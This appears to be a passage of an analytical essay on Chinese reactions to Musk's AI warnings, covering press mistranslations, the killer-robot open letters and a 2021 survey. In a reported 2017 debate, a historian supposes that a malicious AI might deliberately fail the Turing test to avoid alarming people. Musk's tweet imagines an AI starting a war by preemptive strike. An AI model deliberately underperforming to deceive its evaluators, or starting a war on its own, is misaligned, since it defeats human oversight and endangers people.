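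The essay's claims changed in Chinese. Lee had written that AI would transform the world, "not always for the better". In Zhu's quotation, the technology "does not entirely bend to human will" (并不完全以人类的意志为转移), which sounds much more like Musk. It is unclear whether the wording was Zhu's or came from an earlier Chinese version. Zhu also grouped Lee with Musk and Hawking under the heading on AI threat theory. *李开复、马云所见略同*, Zhang Zhiying's (张之颖) report for Huanqiu on 26 June 2017, paired Lee with Jack Ma, who had predicted thirty increasingly unhappy years as AI destroyed jobs. Zhang overstated Lee's certainty. Lee had said that the problem of control "may not" arise for hundreds of years, but Zhang wrote that if it appeared at all, it would be hundreds of years from now.

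Chinese experts also disagreed about jobs. Yi Jianqiang expected work to change form rather than disappear. At the Shanghai conference, Robin Li of Baidu said he was not very worried, because every technical revolution had created new industries, and new jobs could appear even if people could not yet imagine them. Jiang Xiaoyuan, the historian of science who had warned about superintelligence in 2015, saw a contradiction in AI experts promising new jobs while also saying that AI could eventually do more than 90 per cent of all jobs. He asked whether that share included the new ones. A manager from Hangzhou told the *Wenhui Bao* audience that her solar-panel factory had already cut one workshop from more than 300 people to 80.

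Lee may have been right that unemployment was more urgent, but a government can prepare for unemployment and also set safety rules for AI, and Lee never explained why it would have to choose. Hibbard (2017) made another objection in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that the New York Times did not print. Many of the companies Lee listed gave their services away, earned money by putting other people's persuasive messages in them, and collected detailed information about their users and the relationships between them. Hibbard thought that AI could control people in this way long before anyone built the self-aware machine that Lee had in mind.

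### A historian against two scientists

After Wei's lecture on 8 July 2017, Jiang and Yu debated him and Lin Longnian, a brain researcher at East China Normal University. *Wenhui Bao* published the debate ten days later as *人工智能:边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* ("Artificial intelligence: sprinting ahead with original research while braking for ethics", 2017). It was published three days after Musk's speech to the governors, but the debate took place a week before the speech.

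Jiang claimed that mass unemployment would make society permanently unstable and might end with AI destroying humanity. He didn't explain how unemployment would lead to that, which was the weakest part of his case. Lin didn't challenge him on this, and replied that humans and machines each had a 50 per cent chance of wiping out the other. He gave no basis for the figure and may not have meant it very seriously. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should build the machines.

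Lin answered that if China stopped, American and British scientists would continue, and China would again be backward and at the mercy of stronger countries, as it had been a century before. Jiang conceded the point. He compared AI to the atomic bomb, which Einstein had urged President Roosevelt to develop for fear that Germany would get it first. Late in life Einstein signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang considered AI one of the controversial technologies that a country now has no choice but to develop. Lin's argument explains why no country wants to stop alone, but it doesn't make the technology safer. It is also a good reason for the international oversight that Musk had suggested at MIT.

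Jiang then asked Wei what he could do about the harms of driverless cars, which Wei had mentioned in his lecture. Wei replied that scientists would keep pushing the technology forward because they still understood the harms poorly. When asked whether that was a problem, he agreed that it was. He explained that driverless cars have trouble telling traffic lights from other red and green objects, so an engineer could give every junction an internet address and let the car look up the signal there. A hacker could then change the signal and cause a crash, but the engineer would probably try the idea anyway because nobody had done so before. Jiang compared this attitude to raising a tiger on the grounds that it is small and a long way from eating anyone. He said it would be more sensible to consider the danger before deciding whether to raise it. Wei replied that while the risks were small or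 still controllable, researchers thought more about whether something was technically challenging or feasible.

This exchange was more relevant to Musk's concern than any of the arguments about weak AI. Musk feared that developers would press ahead without thinking enough about the consequences, and Wei, a developer himself, admitted that they do.

Lin was more confident. He blamed harm on the people who use science, not on scientists, and told a journalist in the audience that humanity had survived its weapons of mass destruction. He said that species had died out because their environment changed, and that none had destroyed itself. But no earlier species could build nuclear weapons or AI, so their history is weak evidence about the risk.

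Wei did propose a limit on AI research. Countries had passed laws on cloning, and he thought AI might also need a law, under which researchers would hold back when they came to simulating human consciousness. Jiang added that an AI with bad intentions might fail the Turing test on purpose to avoid alarming people. If he was right, researchers might not know when they had reached Wei's limit. Lin predicted that conscious robots would become an important field and that every country would invest heavily in it. Even if every country kept to Wei's limit, it would not protect people from Bostrom's machine, which could be dangerous without being conscious.

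### Regulation and control

Musk's request for government oversight got much less attention than his prediction. Huanqiu discussed the request most fully, in a March 2018 article on why regulating AI would be difficult. Governments usually require companies to disclose how their products work, but this would fail with AI because nobody can see clearly how most of its algorithms reach their decisions. If a driverless car made a mistake, investigators might be unable to find the cause, correct the system or decide who was responsible.

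The writer also imagined a "super AI" with its own awareness and feelings taking over administrative power from people, and wanted legal limits to stop machines from threatening human survival. But the writer gave no verdict on AI threat theory, expecting the answer to become clear in 30 years. A government has to decide earlier, because rules made after that would come too late if the threat turned out to be real.

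By September 2018 some executives were talking about how to control AI. At the Shanghai conference Robin Li said that the highest principle of AI was to be "safe and controllable" (安全可控), and that it should help people grow instead of replacing or surpassing them. Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, asked how to prevent AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person should always be responsible for its decisions, but he offered no solution. Jack Ma said that governments should worry about whether the roads were safe and let the market decide whether taxi drivers kept their jobs. None of the three mentioned Musk in his speech or proposed a regulator. Tan, who had dismissed the idea that robots would rule as a misconception, came closer to Musk's request when he asked legislators for sound laws to avoid AI's possible risks.

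### Were the sceptics typical?

Statements by a few well-known people at conferences and in newspapers cannot show what Chinese researchers in general believed. The best available check is a later survey by Zeng and Sun, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, which collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021. About 29 per cent of respondents were AI scholars or developers, and 63 respondents held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

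| View of strong AI | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| It poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| It should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |

Zeng and Sun asked an open question about the risks, and the most common answer was that people would be unable to control strong AI. Respondents also often mentioned jobs and inequality. Lee had ranked the dangers in almost the reverse order.

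The survey has limits as evidence about 2017. Zeng and Sun published it online and spread it through WeChat, so people interested in the subject were more likely to answer. Some respondents may also have changed their minds in the four years since 2017. People outside AI were more convinced of the existential risk than those who worked in it, which fits the disagreement between Jiang and the scientists. But some leading AI researchers were certainly concerned by then. Liu Yuqing and colleagues, in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), warned that strong AI might bring major safety risks, partly because people might not be able to control a machine with a will of its own. Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun, the dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, co-wrote the paper.

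Like Deng and Wei, most of the survey's respondents expected a long wait for strong AI, which they thought would not arrive before 2050. Fewer than 5 per cent of those with honours expected AI to reach human level by 2030. Yet nearly three-quarters of the same group saw an existential risk in it, whereas Deng concluded that there was nothing to fear.

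## How was Musk's warning of a world war reported in China?

### Putin's remark and Musk's tweets

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, talked about AI to schoolchildren in Yaroslavl. The Next Web's *Elon Musk says AI 'most likely cause' of World War III* (2017) reported that more than a million students watched, most of them by satellite. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* quoted him as saying that AI brought "colossal opportunities" but also threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world", and promised that if Russia took the lead, it would share its knowledge with other countries.

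Musk saw the remark in an article by the technology site The Verge and responded on Twitter on Monday 4 September. *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause of World War III* (Gajanan, 2017) quotes two of his tweets. One began "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and continued "Competition for AI superiority at national level most likely cause of WW3 imo." In the other, Musk wrote that an AI might start the war instead of a country's leaders, if it decided that "a preemptive strike is most probable path to victory".

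The claim that governments could go to war over AI is separate from the claim that an AI could start a war. Governments could fight over AI while the technology was still weak, for example because one feared that a rival was about to pull ahead. To start a war, an AI would need both the means to attack and a goal that an attack would serve, which is closer to Musk's story about the investment fund's AI. Chinese sceptics usually answered Musk's kind of warning by saying that AI was still weak, which addresses the second claim but hardly addresses the first.

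### China Daily's bilingual article

A week later, on 11 September, China Daily's language-learning section published *Elon Musk says AI could lead to third world war* (2017). It alternates English paragraphs, credited to the Guardian, with a Chinese translation by Hu Zihua (胡紫画).

The English and Chinese headlines match, and neither mentions competition between countries. The first sentence of the English article doesn't mention it either, describing AI as a threat to humanity "by starting a third world war", so the omission almost certainly came from the Guardian. Among other English-language reports, The Next Web's headline also named AI itself as the cause, but the headline of Browne's CNBC report, which the South China Morning Post carried in Hong Kong, said Musk thought a global race for AI would be the most likely cause of the war.

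China Daily then made the omission worse. Its article has a Chinese paragraph above the first English one, with no English counterpart. The Chinese paragraph opens with a sentence in quotation marks saying that, where the survival of civilisation is concerned, AI is what could really trigger a third world war, and it attributes this view to Musk. None of the tweets in the article contains this sentence. Anyone who read only the headline and the opening would have thought Musk was warning about machines.

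The body of the article does restore the missing cause, because it prints the tweet about national competition in both languages. Hu also translated the names of the countries, with China first. But several phrases changed on the way into Chinese:

| English text | Chinese text, translated back |
|---|---|
| "soon all countries w strong computer science" | all countries will strengthen and develop computer science |
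| competition is the "most likely cause of WW3" | competition is very likely to trigger (很可能引发) a third world war |
| AI "could be the eventual cause" of the next world war | AI will become the root (将成为……根源) of the next world war |
| Musk's "fear of AI warfare" | Musk's fear of AI launching wars (人工智能发动战争) |
| the weapons "will permit armed conflict" on a larger scale | the weapons will cause (将会造成) armed conflict on an unprecedented scale |

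The first change makes the naming of China sound almost harmless. Musk's terse list seems to mean that China and Russia were already competing and that other capable countries would soon join them. In Hu's version, every country is going to improve its computer science.

Musk said that if a third world war happened, competition over AI would be the most likely cause, but he did not say how likely the war was. The second change makes this a much stronger prediction, because in Hu's Chinese version the competition will very probably lead to a world war. The remaining changes in the table turn possibilities into certainties or make AI start the fighting, so they shift the meaning in the same way as the headline.

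Hu also softened Putin's words, translating "ruler of the world" as "leader of the world" (世界的领导者). Hu probably did not do this to protect Putin, since another Chinese passage in the same article quotes him using the word for "ruler" (统治者). The translation of the tweet about an AI striking first is fairly accurate, although it changes "one of the AI's" to "AI". Musk's plural suggests rival systems, each trying to win for its own side, and that connection to the competition between countries is harder to see in Chinese.

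China Daily printed a third tweet, in which Musk wrote that governments need not follow normal laws and would take companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary". Hu translated it in full. The tweet is hard to reconcile with Musk's July request for government oversight, because in it he presents governments as part of the danger. A national regulator could do little about its own government's race with a rival, though international oversight, which Musk had raised at MIT, might help. The article reports Musk's support for a United Nations ban on autonomous weapons but not his earlier requests for regulation.

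### The suggestion that China was part of the danger

China Daily quoted no Chinese official or researcher in response to Musk's list and did not comment on it. A brief search of Huanqiu, Sina and the news sites The Paper and Guancha found no other reports from that September and no Chinese reply to Musk's naming of China, though there may well have been some.

Musk's tweet gave Chinese media plenty to reply to, since it followed the State Council's AI plan in July and Kai-Fu Lee's June essay on the power that leadership in AI would bring. The closest thing to an answer was Lin Longnian's argument, made before the tweet, that China could not risk stopping alone. This doesn't contradict Musk, who worried that every capable country would reason this way.

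Chinese journalists were still citing the tweet six years later. Chen Zishuai and Jiang Hua began *AI将世界推入"全域竞争时代"* ("AI pushes the world into an 'era of all-domain competition'", 2023) with Putin's remark and Musk's response. Their article appeared in Global Times (环球时报), the newspaper behind the Huanqiu site. They correctly gave competition between countries as the cause of the war Musk warned of, but did not mention that he had named China.

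Chen and Jiang's article opens with Musk's warning about a race, but the rest treats the competition as something countries must adapt to. AI can speed up every step of a military decision, from observing the enemy to acting, so an army that depends on human decision-makers will lose to one that combines people and machines more efficiently. This gives each government a reason to hand more of the decision to machines, which is the most plausible way to get from Musk's first claim to his second, though Chen and Jiang didn't make that connection. Yan Zhanyu, a researcher on national security at a Beijing university, told them that whoever first turned AI into national power would gain the advantage. He also approved of how closely the state, companies and technology work together in China, whereas Musk's third tweet had made the state's power over AI companies sound like a threat.

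### The open letters on autonomous weapons

Musk had supported two open letters about military AI before he wrote the tweets. AI researchers issued the first at a conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015 (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2015). It concerned autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and excluded remotely piloted drones. The signatories thought that autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades" and that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power went ahead with them. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 20,000 people eventually signed, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers.

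The argument resembles Musk's first claim in 2017, since both concern countries escalating in response to each other and neither depends on superintelligence. But the remedy is narrower than the later worry, because a treaty on weapons would leave countries free to compete for superiority in AI generally.

On the surviving evidence, this letter got far more attention in Chinese than anything else Musk signed in these years. *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (Pattillo, 2015) lists 123 Chinese-language articles from July and August 2015, including some from Hong Kong, Taiwan and overseas. Pattillo was an intern at Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for a ban. The list includes a few irrelevant articles, such as one on Philippine defence spending. It records only headlines, which are weak evidence of what the articles contained but good evidence of whom editors thought readers would recognise.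 More than forty of the headlines name Hawking, including all nine that name Musk.

Twenty-two of the 123 headlines are identical because editors on sites from Fujian to Gansu reposted the same item. The headline is a question about whether "robot killers" might become reality, with the news that scientists had signed a letter against them. The first editor left out both men's names, so they were missing from every copy.

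Headlines also differed on what the danger was. Huanqiu's technology channel accurately said that Hawking and Musk were warning of an AI arms race. The Shanghai site Xinmin opened its headline with "AI destroys humanity!" and then said the two had signed a call for a ban, as if the letter were about machines turning on people. *霍金與過千科學家聯署:我不要殺人 A.I* (2015), in Hong Kong's 立場新聞, was more careful. It explained that the threat was people killing one another, not necessarily extermination as in the *Terminator* films, before mentioning that Musk had called AI humanity's greatest threat.

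Musk's older remark lost part of its meaning in at least one translation. *Musk, Hawking, Wozniak* (Howard, 2015), an American report on the letter, quoted the phrase "biggest existential threat". In an undated Chinese version by a user of the website Douban, this became "the biggest threat that exists" (存在的最大威胁), which loses the idea that humanity might not survive. Hu, at China Daily, kept that idea in 2017 with a phrase meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

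Chinese media were already covering China's part in an arms race in 2015. Seven of Pattillo's headlines report that the West feared China would win the race, or that China stood to gain from a ban. Five others, including one from Huanqiu's military channel, report an expert's objection that a ban would be unfair because the West was too far ahead. The two groups contradict each other about who was leading, but both present the letter as a matter of national advantage. Chinese editors had therefore been presenting AI weapons as a contest between China and the West for two years before Musk named China in his tweet.

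The second letter came out on 20 August 2017, two weeks before the tweets. Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017) reports 116 signatories from 26 countries, all founders of AI and robotics companies. They addressed the letter to the UN body that negotiates limits on certain conventional weapons. That body's new expert group had just cancelled its first meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) asks governments to prevent an arms race and "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", but never uses the word "ban". The press release and the English text in China Daily both used it. Hu went slightly further, writing that the signatories asked the UN to forbid research and development (研发) of the weapons.

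The organisers at the Future of Life Institute supplied their own Chinese translation. Their translator wrote that the weapons might escalate conflict to an unprecedented scale, which is closer to the English than Hu's wording that they would cause conflict on that scale.

Two of the signatories, James Chow of UBTECH Robotics and Robert Li of Sankobot, ran companies in China. China Daily mentioned only Musk and "more than 100" others. Chow and Li would have been obvious choices for a Chinese newspaper to quote, and quoting them would have shown readers that people in China shared the worry.

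### Autonomous weapons in a science newspaper

Between the two letters, on 10 April 2016, *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) devoted a large part of a page to the subject. Liu Xia (刘霞) compiled the article, *机器人上战场 道德安全成问题* ("Robots on the battlefield raise problems of ethics and safety"), from foreign reports, chiefly one by Fox News on a discussion at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It opens by saying that machines rising against their human masters, a familiar plot in science fiction, might become a real threat according to experts. The experts Liu Xia quotes were instead worried about weapons that behave unethically and weapons that an enemy takes over, and the article does not return to the idea of an uprising.

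Paul Scharre, an American specialist in autonomous weapons, said that none existed yet. The laws of war did not forbid them, he said, but making a machine obey those laws would be very hard. Even if engineers managed it, they could not build a system that nobody could hack. Liu Xia gave the example of an American stealth drone that Iran said it had hijacked in 2011, a claim the US military denied. The closest thing to an autonomous weapon in the article is Israel's Harop, a drone that can circle for six hours before diving onto a target with a 15-kilogram warhead.

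Liu Xia does not mention Musk or the open letter, or discuss an arms race. The first expert in the article is Toby Walsh, the Australian professor who helped to organise both letters. He says that autonomous weapons were among the main concerns "we" had listed the year before. He may have meant the letter, but Chinese readers had no way of knowing. The military examples are American, Israeli and Iranian, so readers learned about a problem with other countries' weapons.

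On the same page, two Xinhua reporters asked whether AI threatens humanity and answered that it would remain a tool. They cited experts who were optimistic about controlling it because the world was relatively peaceful even though people had already created nuclear and biological technology capable of destroying civilisation. The signatories of the 2015 letter had given a reason to doubt that comparison. Nuclear weapons need costly materials that are hard to obtain, whereas autonomous weapons would be cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce, and would sooner or later reach the black market.
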